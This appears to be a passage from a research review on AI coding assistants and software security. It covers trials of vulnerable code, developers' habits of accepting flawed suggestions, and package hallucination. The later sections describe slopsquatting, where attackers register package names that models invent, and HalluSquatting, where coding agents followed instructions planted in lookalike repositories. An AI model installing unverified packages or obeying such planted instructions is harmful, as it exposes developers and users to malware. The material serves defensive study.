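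An assistant makes code less secure only if the suggestions developers accept are less secure than the code they would have written themselves. The effect on security depends on the developers and the task as much as on the model.

Sandoval and colleagues' data allow a rough check of the model. The researchers traced each flaw in the assisted group's code to its origin. Suggestions, whether students kept or edited them, supplied 34% of the code and 36% of the flaws. Students typed 60% of the code and 63% of the flaws themselves. (The rest is rounding and code the researchers did not attribute.) Suggested and typed code had nearly the same rate of flaws, so the model predicts almost no effect, which is what the trial found.

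The results therefore depend heavily on how well developers do the particular task unaided. Looking back at the trial in 2026, Sandoval notes that everyone makes so many errors in C that a difference between the groups could be lost among them, and that the answer might be different for web programming. In the Java trial, the control group did so badly that the Copilot group could not have done much worse. There was more room to do worse in Perry and colleagues' trial, where between 21% and 50% of the control group wrote secure answers to the four tasks on which the assisted group did worse.

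However, a developer's general skill is a poor guide to this baseline. In Jost and colleagues' trial, developers with and without security experience scored about the same when they worked without AI (1.81 and 1.80). With paid Gemini, the inexperienced ones averaged 2.68 and the experienced ones 2.00. The inexperienced developers may have scored higher because they used more of Gemini's code and it was better than their own. In the model's terms, that would mean they had a higher $s$ while $m$ was below $h$. Each group had only 19 to 31 members, so the pattern may not replicate.

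Task difficulty has a clearer effect on whether code works than on whether it is secure. Asare and colleagues suggest that people stop thinking about security when they struggle with a hard problem, while Copilot's suggestions are no less secure than usual. This is plausible, but their result was not statistically significant. The Java trial gives it little support, because Copilot's large advantage on the harder task was in finishing the program, and most of the same misuses remained.

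The first two trials both used Codex models, and Perry and colleagues, who found harm, had the stronger one, so the age of the model can't explain why the two trials conflict. It may help explain why later results look better. Perry and colleagues' assistant was poor by later standards. The assisted group wrote fully correct code less often than the control group on four of the five tasks, so the assistant was little help even with making programs work. SQL injection was also more common with the assistant in that trial (36% against 21%), but in Jost and colleagues' trial it was about half as common with Gemini as without it. The people, languages and tasks were different too, so this comparison is only weak evidence of progress.

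Asking developers for secure code doesn't neatly explain the trials' different results either, since the three trials in which researchers asked for it most clearly still found no significant benefit. Developers often didn't pass the request on to the assistant. In Perry and colleagues' trial, 1% of prompts mentioned security, and in the Java trial most developers never raised it with Copilot. The model then had to infer from the task that security mattered. Passing the request on can help. When Mousavi and colleagues later asked Copilot to review the same code, it fixed some of the misuses, and *The AI tool can't make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) found that explicit security instructions could lead developers with assistants to store passwords securely.

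### More working code, more vulnerable code

Except for Perry and colleagues, the researchers based their main security comparisons on code that at least compiled, and usually on code that worked. This is reasonable, since broken code rarely reaches users. But if an assistant changes who manages to finish, the developers who finish with it are no longer comparable to those who finish without it, even if they were randomly assigned.

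An assistant can lower the share of working programs that are secure without making anyone's code less secure, if it helps less experienced developers finish. Suppose 22 developers try a task without an assistant. Only the 10 most experienced finish, and 5 of their programs are secure. Another 22, with the same mix of experience, have an assistant. Their 10 most experienced members do exactly as well, but 10 less experienced ones also finish, and 2 of those programs are secure. The secure share of working programs is 35% rather than 50%, even though the number of secure programs is 7 rather than 5, because the number of vulnerable ones is 13 rather than 5.

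The total number of flaws can therefore rise while the rate stays the same. In the Java trial, every working Gmail program had security flaws, with or without Copilot. Copilot doubled the number of working programs, so the number of working programs with flaws also doubled, from 10 to 20. In Sandoval and colleagues' trial, the assisted students wrote 47% more functions that compiled (204 against 139). Those functions contained 56% more severe flaws (451 against 290), although the number per function was only 6% higher.

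Whether this counts as harm depends on what developers would have done without Copilot. The 12 who failed to finish the Gmail program without it had a two-hour limit for both tasks. At work, most of them would presumably have carried on, and their finished programs would probably have had the same flaws. In that case, Copilot only helps developers finish a vulnerable program sooner. But if an assistant makes programming easy enough that people build programs they would otherwise never have built, the extra vulnerabilities are a harm to weigh against the value of the extra software.

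This kind of selection does not explain Perry and colleagues' result, because their percentages include everyone in each group, whether or not the code worked. Other researchers could also avoid the problem by reporting what share of everyone who started a task ended up with working, secure code, and what share ended up with working but vulnerable code.

### Trials with coding agents

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned developers to work with or without a coding agent and then measured the security of the resulting code. Among the closest studies, Bappy and colleagues studied 14 professionals using an agent, Gemini CLI, but had no group working without one. Borg and colleagues (2025) ran a larger controlled experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professionals. Some participants added a feature to a Java web application with or without AI assistance, and others then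 extended the resulting code without AI. The experiment found no significant difference between the AI-assisted and unassisted code in how easily the second group could extend it, but it did not measure security.

The earlier trials are a poor guide to what such a trial would find. Students typed most of the program themselves, which averaged their errors with the assistant's. When an agent writes nearly all the code, $s$ is close to 1, and the effect on security is roughly the whole difference between the agent's code and the developer's own. Current agents write much better code than Codex did, so their code could be more secure than the developer's on many tasks. But most of the benchmarks lack a fair human comparison, so $h$ is unknown.

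Researchers would also have to record the commands developers approved while working, because the finished program would not show any harm those commands did.

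## Why developers accept flawed code

The trials compared finished programs, so they reveal little about how participants decided to keep flawed suggestions. Researchers who have observed developers making that decision find that they usually check the code, but often in ways that can't expose the flaw. In the most detailed experiment, participants did more than the required test in 65 of 71 attempts at a task with a hidden defect, yet they fixed the defect in only 28. The defects were ordinary programming errors, not security flaws, so other studies have to show how far the pattern holds for security.

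### What a developer can judge by

A developer deciding whether to keep a suggestion can read the code, read the assistant's explanation, run the program or run the tests. Running the code quickly shows whether it works but rarely whether it is safe, so the developer has to judge safety mostly by reading, which is harder than it seems.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals. Participants saw short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, a line of code that states what must be true of the function's result. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, which is no better than guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases, and experienced programmers did no better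 than the rest.

One function returned the items that two lists have in common. Its faulty assertion rejected correct answers if a shared item appeared twice in the first list, and only 10% of the people who judged it noticed the fault. People often check an assertion by matching its parts against the description of the function. That works well when a part is missing, but to catch this fault they had to think of an input that would make the assertion fail.

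Written explanations did not help overall. When an explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions, people were less accurate than with a precise explanation, but more confident than with no explanation (4.25 versus 3.99).

### An experiment with silent defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied the whole process of accepting an agent's work. In the study, 36 people with at least basic Python skills used a coding agent to produce six short functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one that visibly failed the tests, and one with a silent defect, which passed the provided tests and showed only on closer inspection.

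Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. Each function had to pass a set of basic tests before they could hand it in, and they were warned in the instructions that passing did not guarantee that it met every requirement.

In one task, the agent had to add up each customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but its code ignored refunds. Anyone who tested a charge followed by an equal refund would have seen a balance above zero. Nine of the 12 people who encountered this defect fixed it. In another task, the agent had to merge overlapping class times in a room's timetable, but its code also merged classes that ran back to back. Only 1 of 12 people fixed this defect, although on average they rated their confidence that the finished function met every requirement at 4.08 out of 5.

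Overall, participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%. All six defects broke requirements stated in the task description. Security flaws often break requirements that nobody wrote down, so developers may miss more of them, but this experiment didn't test that.

### Where the checking stopped

The researchers followed each attempt through recordings of what participants typed, ran and asked the agent. This table shows how the 71 attempts ended.

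| How far the participant got | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Examined a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

The largest group of failures came from general checks. Participants reran the example they had been given, or asked the agent to check its code without saying what to look for. An example that worked the first time will work again, though both checks feel like verification. One participant who did better noticed that the requirements covered mixed upper and lower case but the supplied example didn't, and wrote a test for it that failed immediately.

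After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their first three functions had actually performed. Participants had fixed 10 of 36 silent defects before this feedback, and they fixed 18 of 35 after it. They did some extra checking about as often as before (91% of attempts, compared with about 92%), but they more often produced evidence that exposed the defect (57% of attempts, up from 42%) and more often understood it. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Participants had also learned that the tasks contained traps, which developers at work don't usually know.

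### Confidence and time

People who missed a silent defect rarely suspected it. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), participants rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when participants had fixed the defect, and it did not fall significantly after they saw their first-round results. This mismatch between confidence and accuracy also appeared in the security trials by Perry and colleagues and by Mousavi and colleagues, though in the latter it was about as common without an assistant.

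Participants had a better sense of how thoroughly they had checked. Sixteen of them fixed one silent defect but missed another, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, for the defect they fixed. Developers might therefore learn more from asking whether they checked the code as carefully as usual than from asking whether they are sure.

Attempts that ended in a fix took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 minutes for those that did not. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the figures don't show that five more minutes of reading would have exposed the defect. Participants in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment had nothing to repair, and the gap was smaller. They took 123 seconds on average when they correctly rejected a faulty assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. Even that difference could arise because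 people look longer once they suspect a fault.

### Vigilance after a visible failure

Participants fixed silent defects in the agent's code in 12 of 24 attempts (50%) when the defect came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 (9%) when they had done one task with correct code in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure made people alert and that a single success was enough to relax them again.

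The 9% rests on a single success among six people. The paper's totals also imply one more success after a visible failure than these two groups contain, and if it belonged to the smaller group, that group's rate would double to 18%. Participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure in each round fixed 39% of the silent defects. If alertness had merely worn off, the rate should have fallen back to about that level, rather than to 9%. The difference remained statistically significant after adjusting for task difficulty, but the researchers call it suggestive rather than conclusive.

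### Security left until the review

Bappy and colleagues interviewed 15 professional developers about how they keep code secure, and 14 of them then did a programming task with an agent in the same session. According to the paper's main results, none of the 14 put a security requirement in their first prompt, although one passage gives the number who left it out as 12. Some had named the relevant kinds of vulnerability only minutes earlier.

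The researchers conclude that assistants move security thinking from writing code to reviewing it. A programmer who writes a database query by hand has to decide how to insert the user's input, and may think of SQL injection in the process. An assistant has already made that decision by the time the developer sees the code. The developer has to notice it, often under pressure to finish, and nothing in the code marks it as more important than the lines around it. Participants in the study said they trusted routine and security-critical code to a similar degree.

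Of the two participants who caught an unstated security problem, one recognised the flaw in the profile-updating code when reading it. The other fixed a fault in a file-upload function, then asked the agent whether any security concerns remained. The agent mentioned attacks that overload a service with traffic, which the developer admitted they had not considered.

The study clearly shows that developers can know about security and still not ask for it. The evidence that assistants caused this is weaker, because the researchers had no comparison group working without an assistant and relied on developers' memories of how they used to work. People writing code by hand neglect security too. In the Java trial by Mousavi and colleagues, nobody added the missing check on the server's name, with or without Copilot. The study session may also have made some participants less careful than usual.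 One was satisfied with the agent's code but said it would not have been good enough at work.

### What predicts acceptance at work

Small studies show how individuals decide, but company records can show how accepted suggestions differ from the rest over months of normal work. Jiang and colleagues analysed 66,329 code completions that a large technology company's assistant showed to 113 developers on 12 projects over six months.

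The best predictors of whether a developer accepted a suggestion were the version of the code editor and the share of suggestions the developer had accepted in the previous week. Developers accepted more suggestions in older versions of the editor. The company attributes this to outdated training data, which made the model's suggestions less suited to newer software. The project's past acceptance rate also helped predict acceptance. Neither the length of a suggestion nor its similarity to the preceding code distinguished accepted suggestions from rejected ones.

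A small neural network could predict, before a suggestion appeared, whether a developer would accept it. The network used 12 features of this kind, none of which described the suggestion itself, and was right 92% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions.

A developer with a high acceptance rate may accept code out of habit, whatever it contains, or may simply do the kind of work that the assistant handles well. The researchers did not measure whether suggestions were correct, which is what a careful developer would respond to. They did not measure security either, so the data can't show whether people who accept more suggestions also accept a larger share of the vulnerable ones.

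### Automation bias

A common explanation for why developers accept flawed code is automation bias, the tendency to favour a suggestion because it comes from an automated system and to look less hard for evidence against it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a research survey, attributes this bias partly to fluent explanations and tidy code, which can make an answer look more reliable than it is.

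Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, found signs that being told AI wrote a piece of code makes developers less likely to choose it. They gave 93 people, 79 of them students, two AI-written repairs for each of four real vulnerabilities. After participants chose one, the researchers falsely told them that a human had written one of the pair and let them choose again. Participants tended to switch towards the repair labelled as human-written, and some admitted to a prejudice against AI, though most explained their final choice without considering who had written the code.

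The experiment does not rule out automation bias in everyday work, where developers seldom have a colleague's version to switch to. People can also distrust AI in general and still stop watching a tool that keeps succeeding. In interviews Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one user described checking an assistant's work at first, then deciding "I can offload this" once it seemed to be doing well. Bappy and colleagues' participants mostly rated their trust in AI between 4 and 7 out of 10, but 12 of the 14 still missed the unstated security problems. General doubts about AI evidently don't reliably lead people to inspect a particular piece of code.

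Participants in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment also leaned towards acceptance, but the experiment included no human-written assertions for comparison. People could lean the same way regardless of who wrote the code if it is harder to spot errors than to confirm that correct code is correct.

### Lack of security knowledge

In the briefing paper *Insecure by design?*, Glas, Nirschl and colleagues argue that many developers treat working code as good enough because they do not know what else to look for. On this view, they skip security checks because they are unaware that there might be a vulnerability, not necessarily because they are careless.

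Skill did help with silent defects. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. How often participants used AI agents made no difference. General experience seems to matter less for security. The developer who spotted the flaw in the profile code had about two years' experience, and some more senior participants missed critical problems. Knowledge of the particular weakness probably matters more, as in Perry and colleagues' file task.

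But developers who know about security often don't think of it when they need to, as Bappy and colleagues' participants show. A reassuring test result may make this worse. In the experiment with the two repairs, everyone knew that both had passed the relevant tests. Professionals mentioned security in 27% of their reasons for choosing a repair, compared with 49% for students, and mentioned good coding practice more often than students did. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals took security for granted because of the tests. With only 14 professionals, this is a guess, but if it is right, passing tests can draw even knowledgeable people's attention away from security.

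### Time pressure and saved effort

Developers often say they check less when they are in a hurry. One of Bappy and colleagues' participants blamed executives for pushing AI tools without understanding the risks. None of these studies varied the deadline, so they can't show how much difference time pressure makes. The problem can occur without it. Dissanayake and colleagues let participants continue until they were satisfied, and the participants still left 61% of the silent defects unfixed.

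Checking less can also be sensible. Suppose that a suggestion has a probability $p$ of containing a flaw, that a check would find the flaw with probability $d$, and that missing it would cost $L$. If the check costs $c$, it is worth doing when

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

If 1 suggestion in 50 is flawed, a check finds half of the flaws, and each flaw takes ten hours to fix later, checking a suggestion saves six minutes on average (0.02 × 0.5 × 600). The check is therefore worthwhile only if it takes less than six minutes. For a throwaway script, where a flaw might waste only a few minutes, hardly any checking would be worthwhile. One participant in the silent-defect experiment said they made less effort because the tasks "felt low stakes."

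A study of ordinary programming also suggests that convenience matters more than deference to the AI. Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, watched 14 developers and classified 808 actions that involved an AI model. They linked 156 to a preference for immediate results and 102 to a group of biases that includes automation bias. These counts depend on how the researchers interpreted each action, and one action could belong to several groups. Calling a quick choice a bias also assumes that it was a mistake, but about 70% of the actions linked to immediate results never had to be undone. That doesn't show that the code was secure.

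A deliberate choice to save effort can't fully explain why developers accept flawed code. People who knowingly skip a check should be unsure of the result, but most of those who missed a silent defect were confident. Most of them had also put effort ($c$) into checks that had almost no chance ($d$) of finding the defect, and they took the results as good evidence.

The explanation that best fits these studies is that developers try to save effort but misjudge the risk, and that gaps in their knowledge make the misjudgement worse. All three quantities on the left of the formula are easy to misjudge when it is applied to security. A developer who accepts a hundred suggestions soon learns how many of them work, but may never learn how many are vulnerable, so $p$ can seem lower than it is. A passing test can make $d$ seem high even if the test has nothing to do with security. Much of $L$ may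 fall on the program's users, whose losses the developer may not count. This explanation is partly an inference, because none of the researchers asked developers to estimate these quantities before deciding how much to check.

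## Packages that assistants invent and attackers register

Even a careful reader who could spot a flaw in a function can't tell from the code whether a package name is real. In tests from April 2026, five models from four leading AI companies invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. Few of those names have become dangerous so far. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 had appeared on a public registry about six months later, and one of those has a record of malware.

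### How an invented name becomes an attack

In slopsquatting, an attacker asks a model many programming questions, collects the package names it invents, and registers a malicious package under one of them. The malicious code runs when a developer or coding agent later gets the same name from a model and installs the package. Until the attacker registers the name, the installation fails, as it did for a coding agent described by the security company Trend Micro.

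The attacker needs a package name that models will produce again, but doesn't need contact with the victim or special access to the model. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), a large study of invented names, reports that registering a package is free and that neither PyPI nor npm reviews a newcomer's first upload. Its survey of five models cost about $1,160 in fees.

### Why the same names come back

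A model that answers without checking a registry generates a package name in fragments, choosing each one according to what usually follows in its training text. The name can sound right even if no such package exists. Similar questions make the same fragments likely, so the model can invent the same name repeatedly. In the first large study of the problem, by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), 43% of the invented names recurred consistently when the researchers repeated a prompt.

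Different models also invent some of the same package names. Churilov found 104 that all five models invented, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript, and suggests two causes, though the study tests neither directly. One is that the models were trained on the same tutorials and forum posts, which often call a package by a name that can't be used to install it. For example, Python programmers write `import PIL` to use the image library Pillow, but must install it as `pillow`. A model trained on many examples of `import PIL` may put `PIL` in an install command.

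The other suggested cause is that models stretch naming conventions too far. The JavaScript framework Ember gives some of its internal modules names that look like npm packages, and all five models treated four of these as packages. (Those four are harmless, because Ember owns the prefix and no outsider can register a name under it.)

Just over half of the 104 names differ by a single character from the name of an existing package, so a developer could easily mistake one for the real package. Most invented names are shared by fewer models. On average, each pair of the five models shared 22% of their combined invented names.

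A made-up package name can also spread without any model inventing it again. Callahan, writing for the news site Forkast, describes one that reached 237 code repositories in January 2026 through agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that give an agent new abilities. Each copy could lead an agent to try to install the package, although the spread of the name is not itself an attack.

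### How often models invent packages

The usual baseline is a 2025 study by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, who collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models released by mid-2024. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they recommended, while open models, which anyone can download and run, invented 21.7%.

Churilov asked five newer models 39,969 questions each from the same collection, half about Python and half about JavaScript.

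| Model | Invented share of all packages mentioned | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 4.4% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 5.1% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 5.6% | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 5.5% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 6.0% | 2.7% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the worst figure in the first column and the best in the last. It gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions, and there were no package names in those empty answers.

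These numbers come from the paper's fourth version (November 2026) and replace those in earlier versions, which gave a range of 4.6% to 6.1% and 127 shared names. The earlier versions relied on 2025 package lists, which lacked some newer packages, and their error counts included correct import statements whose import name differed from the package name. For the fourth version, Churilov checked each name against the live registries twice, by two methods, and counted it as invented only if the package didn't exist when the model wrote it.

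Measured rates of package hallucination depend a good deal on what counts as a missing package. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) found that rates for Python rose by up to 9.4 percentage points if they counted the language's built-in modules, which no registry lists because they come with Python.

Commercial models have barely improved by Churilov's measure since 2024, when the best of them, GPT-4 Turbo, invented package names at a rate of 3.59%. Open models have changed more, and one of them, DeepSeek V3.2, now does about as well as the commercial ones. Churilov tested five models, not including the newest, and gave them no search tool. An agent that looks up package names could do much better. However, the questions have been public since January 2025, so the models may have seen them in training,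 which would make the measured rates too low.

The rates also varied with the source of the questions. Across the five models, invented names made up 2.3% to 3.1% of packages in answers to questions from the forum Stack Overflow, and 4.8% to 5.4% in answers to AI-written questions.

Small models that run on a developer's own computer invent packages much more often. Djire and colleagues asked eight open models to list useful packages for a task, and the share of listed packages that were invented ranged from 16.1% for a Mistral model to 47.9% for the smaller of two Qwen models. In all three model families where they tested two sizes, the larger model invented a smaller share.

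Compressing a model to fit on modest hardware can make it invent more packages. *Secure or Suspect* (Haque, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen models on writing commands to install packages for the programming language Go. Moderate compression usually raised the share of packages that were invented by a few percentage points. Under heavy compression, the smallest model's share rose from 53.6% to 98.8% on one set of tasks. One larger model was an exception, with its share falling from 34.0% to 10.2% on another set.

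### From 199,840 answers to 25 registrations

Churilov checked the registries again on 7 and 8 November 2026, a little over six months after the tests, to see which of the invented names someone had registered.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Answers from the five models | 199,840 |
| Mentions of packages that didn't exist | 6,363 |
| Different invented names | 2,282 |
| Names that somebody later registered | 25 |
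| Registrations with a record of malware | 1 |

About 2.7% of the answers contained an invented package, and somebody later registered 1.1% of the invented names. The product of these rates, 0.03% or about 58 of the 199,840 answers, is not a usable estimate of how many answers point to a registered package, let alone a malicious one.

The main problem with counting registrations is that the models invent some names far more often than others. The 104 names that all five models invented make up less than 5% of the list but 42% of the mentions. Each appeared 26 times on average, compared with 1.7 times for the rest. Registering one of these shared names would therefore reach, on average, about 15 times as many answers as registering one of the others, though each counts as one registration.

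A better calculation goes name by name. Let $q_i$ be the share of answers that contain the name $i$, let $m_i$ be 1 if a malicious package is available under that name and 0 otherwise, and let $a_i$ be the chance that whoever receives the answer installs the package. If no answer contains more than one such name, then

$$\text{share of answers that lead to a malicious installation} = \sum_i q_i \times m_i \times a_i$$

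Multiplying the averages gives the true figure only if the three quantities are unrelated. Attackers have a reason to prefer common names, and if they do, the true figure is higher than the product. The data so far show no such preference. About 1% of names gained an owner in both groups (1 of the 104 shared names and 24 of the 2,178 others). But with so few registrations, a real preference could easily go undetected.

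All 25 packages appeared after the models had written the names, so none of the 199,840 answers could have led anyone to them at the time. The risk comes from answers that models give later. $a_i$ is also unknown, because none of these studies observed developers or agents deciding in everyday work whether to install an invented package.

Publishing the names doesn't seem to have led to many registrations either. Churilov sent the list of shared names in confidence to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket, then accidentally published it the next day, 30 April. It stayed public until November. In the main comparison, none of 87 names from the public list had been registered, compared with 2 of 101 similar unpublished names. The groups were too small for the comparison to detect anything but a large effect.

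### Attacks, reservations and researchers' tests

Registering an invented name isn't necessarily an attack, because researchers and companies also register names to keep attackers from using them. Of the 25 registered packages, one is listed in a public database of malicious packages, and npm has replaced it with a harmless placeholder. Another is a placeholder that its publisher calls a reservation, and a third is empty. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of the other 22, so more of them could be malicious.

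The models suggested at least 23 other names that attackers had used for malware before the tests, and the registries had since removed that malware. The attackers didn't necessarily get these names from AI models. They may have been counting on typing errors or imitating a real package.

None of this shows that anyone was infected after following an AI suggestion, because Churilov counted registrations, not installations. Security researchers have warned about this risk for years. Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security reported in June 2023 that ChatGPT often recommended libraries that didn't exist. ITPro's *Hackers take advantage of AI hallucinations to sneak malicious software packages* describes his later warning that attackers were starting to exploit such names. The malicious npm registration fits that warning, but one case is little evidence of how common the practice is.

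#### HalluSquatting

News reports can make it hard to tell an attack from an experiment. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), the original paper on HalluSquatting, covers code repositories on GitHub and agent skills on a marketplace called ClawHub. Callahan presents HalluSquatting, which became public in July 2026, as an attack on invented packages, but the paper doesn't test PyPI or npm packages. It also doesn't report any real victims. The researchers registered the names themselves, offered harmless copies of the real projects, and tried out the harmful instructions on test machines that held fake credentials.

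A GitHub address contains the owner's name and the project's name. People tend to remember only the project's name, so when a developer tells an agent to clone (download a copy of) a project, the model has to supply the owner's. Six models got the address wrong in 92.4% of answers about ten popular projects from 2025, compared with 0.9% for five famous projects from before 2019, which were probably in the models' training data. Many of the wrong addresses belonged to existing accounts, but 27% of the answers about the recent projects gave an address that anyone could have registered.

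For one project, Spira and colleagues registered the most common wrong address and tested six coding assistants, with 20 trials for each combination of assistant and attack. In between 20% and 65% of trials, the assistant followed instructions planted in the copy. In a separate test of 14 skills, the personal assistant OpenClaw chose an unregistered name in 127 of 140 attempts. The researchers had selected many of those skills because their names were easy to confuse.

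These rates are far higher than Churilov's, mainly because the tasks are close to the worst case. Without searching, a model has no information about who owns a project that appeared after its training ended. Churilov's questions covered ordinary programming, where most packages are old and well known.

### Checking that a package exists

The simplest defence is to check that a package name exists in the registry before installing it, but this lets through any invented name that someone has registered, and only those names can carry malware. In Churilov's data, 2,257 of the 2,282 invented names (98.9%) were still missing from the registries in November 2026. The check would have rejected them, but trying to install them would only have produced an error anyway. It would have let through the 25 names that had an owner.

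Checking whether a package exists is still useful because it lets the assistant correct an invented name immediately and stops the name from sitting in a project's list of packages until someone registers it. The check doesn't protect against an attacker who has already registered the name.

In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) argue that this gap is large. Their checker for small open models looks up each package on PyPI, then uses a classifier to judge whether an existing package looks suspicious. It raised 179 warnings, 90 of them for packages already on PyPI. The paper's summary therefore states that half of the names invented by small local models already exist there.

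That summary goes further than the data. The 179 are warnings, not distinct names, and 36 of the 90 concern a single name, `pil`. Programs that use Pillow correctly import it as `PIL`, so some of those warnings may have been about correct code. Another 18 are short forms of real projects' names, such as `faiss` for `faiss-cpu`. Raj and Sahu also didn't establish which of the existing packages were harmful or even of poor quality, so their figure doesn't show that attackers have registered half of the names small models invent. But a wrong name often led to somebody else's package instead of an error message, so checking that a package exists is not enough.

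The classifier relies mostly on two facts from PyPI's records, the number of maintainers and whether the package links to GitHub. It scored 0.98 on average, where 1 means it flagged every bad name with no false alarms. A simple handwritten rule based on the same two facts scored 0.99. But each test set contained only 2 to 12 bad names. An attacker could also fill in the records to look convincing, which Raj and Sahu didn't test, and a legitimate new package may look suspicious for months.

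They also connected the checker to a model that tried again after a warning, with the task passing to a larger model if it kept failing. Out of 300 requests, 186 produced code without a warning at the first attempt, and 228 had done so by the end. More than a third of the requests were deliberate traps, and problems were rare on routine tasks. However, an answer counted as clean if the checker raised no warning, so a malicious package that the checker missed would have counted as a success. The larger model succeeded on only 14 of the 85 requests it received, probably because both models came from the Llama family and tended to invent the same names.

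### Allowlists, lockfiles and waiting periods

A stricter rule is to install only packages on an approved list (an allowlist). *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule while the model was writing. Once the model starts an install command, the program blocks any fragment that can't lead to a name on the list. Invented names fell to zero for all five models tested, and each response took 0.05 to 0.3 seconds longer.

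PackMonitor's result of zero follows from its design, and it means only that every name was on the list. If the list is a complete copy of PyPI, it includes whatever attackers have uploaded there. A company that lists only packages it has examined gets much stronger protection, but somebody has to examine each new package that a developer wants. PackMonitor also acts only on install commands, so a model can still write an invented name in an import statement, and a developer or another tool may then try to install it.

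A list of allowed packages copied from the registry before an attacker registered a name will block that name, but it will also block every legitimate package added since the copy was made.

A lockfile records the exact version of every package a project uses, usually with a digital fingerprint of the contents, so that later installations fetch the same files. This protects the project if someone tampers with a package afterwards. But if a developer has already installed an attacker's package, installations from the lockfile will copy it to other machines. Lockfiles are more useful against slopsquatting when automatic builds refuse to install anything the lockfile doesn't list. A new package then can't be added during a build, and adding one to the lockfile creates a visible change that a colleague can question.

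Some package managers can also refuse anything published in the last few days. This gives registries and security companies time to find malware, and it would stop an attack in which the victim installs the package soon after the attacker uploads it. But a short wait protects only briefly. In Churilov's data, the 24 registrations of unpublished names came between 13 and 153 days after 30 April. By 7 November the newest was 38 days old, so a seven-day rule would no longer have blocked any of them. Waiting helps only if somebody examines the package in the meantime, and a package with few downloads may not attract much attention.

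None of the experiments described here tested lockfiles or waiting periods, so the argument for both rests on how they work. Liu and colleagues studied allowlists, but they measured invented package names rather than malicious installations.

### Letting the assistant look names up

Djire and colleagues tested a kind of registry lookup on their eight small models. Before a model answered, a program searched a list of real packages for the five that best matched the request and added them to the prompt. The table shows the average share of invented names across the eight models.

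| Language | Without lookup | With lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 22.2% | 11.5% |
| JavaScript | 23.4% | 36.1% |
| Ruby | 35.1% | 11.7% |
| Rust | 38.2% | 13.3% |

Lookup cut the average over all four languages from 29.7% to 18.1%, the largest improvement of the seven methods Djire and colleagues tried. But it made seven of the eight models worse at JavaScript. They suspect a fault in the npm search index or its settings, so a team that adds a lookup should measure whether it helps.

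Asking a model to check and revise its own answer helped less, with an average of 25.6%. Making the model always pick the likeliest next token gave the same average without extra steps. When the question contained made-up package names, the share of invented packages rose by up to 45 percentage points. Lookup and self-checking worked better on such questions than methods that only change how a model picks its words.

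Spira and colleagues tested Cursor CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. When the agent searched the web first, 93.4% of the repository addresses it gave were correct, compared with only 4 of 442 (0.9%) when it didn't. The agent chose when to search, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways.

A comparison of two versions of the same product makes it more likely that searching reduces wrong addresses. With the same model and project, a version from January 2026 searched in 5% to 15% of runs and gave a wrong address in 65% to 75%. When told to clone the project, the April version searched in 95% of runs and was wrong in about 6%. When asked to print the command instead, it searched in only 10% of runs and was wrong in 90%. A developer who asks for a command to paste may therefore get a less reliable answer than one who lets the agent clone the project.

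Spira and colleagues recommend that assistants enforce a search before every download instead of leaving the choice to the model. This would help, but for one project with an ambiguous name, Google's Gemini 3 Flash searched every time and still gave a wrong address in 55% of runs. Attackers can also promote a real but malicious package through documentation that agents read, and a lookup will then confirm that the package exists.

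### Retraining the model

Retraining is meant to stop a model from inventing package names. The 2025 baseline study showed that further training on examples without invented packages could lower one model's rate of inventing them to 2.66%. According to Liu and colleagues, such training could also make a model considerably worse at programming.

In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) developed a method meant to avoid that damage. The model writes code for a set of prompts and lists the packages the code needs, and a program checks the names against PyPI. Training then makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while keeping the rest of the text close to what the model would have written before. Once a prompt stops producing invented names, the model rewords it and the process starts again. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language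 Models via Model Editing* (2026) changes only selected parts of a model, using a small set of examples.

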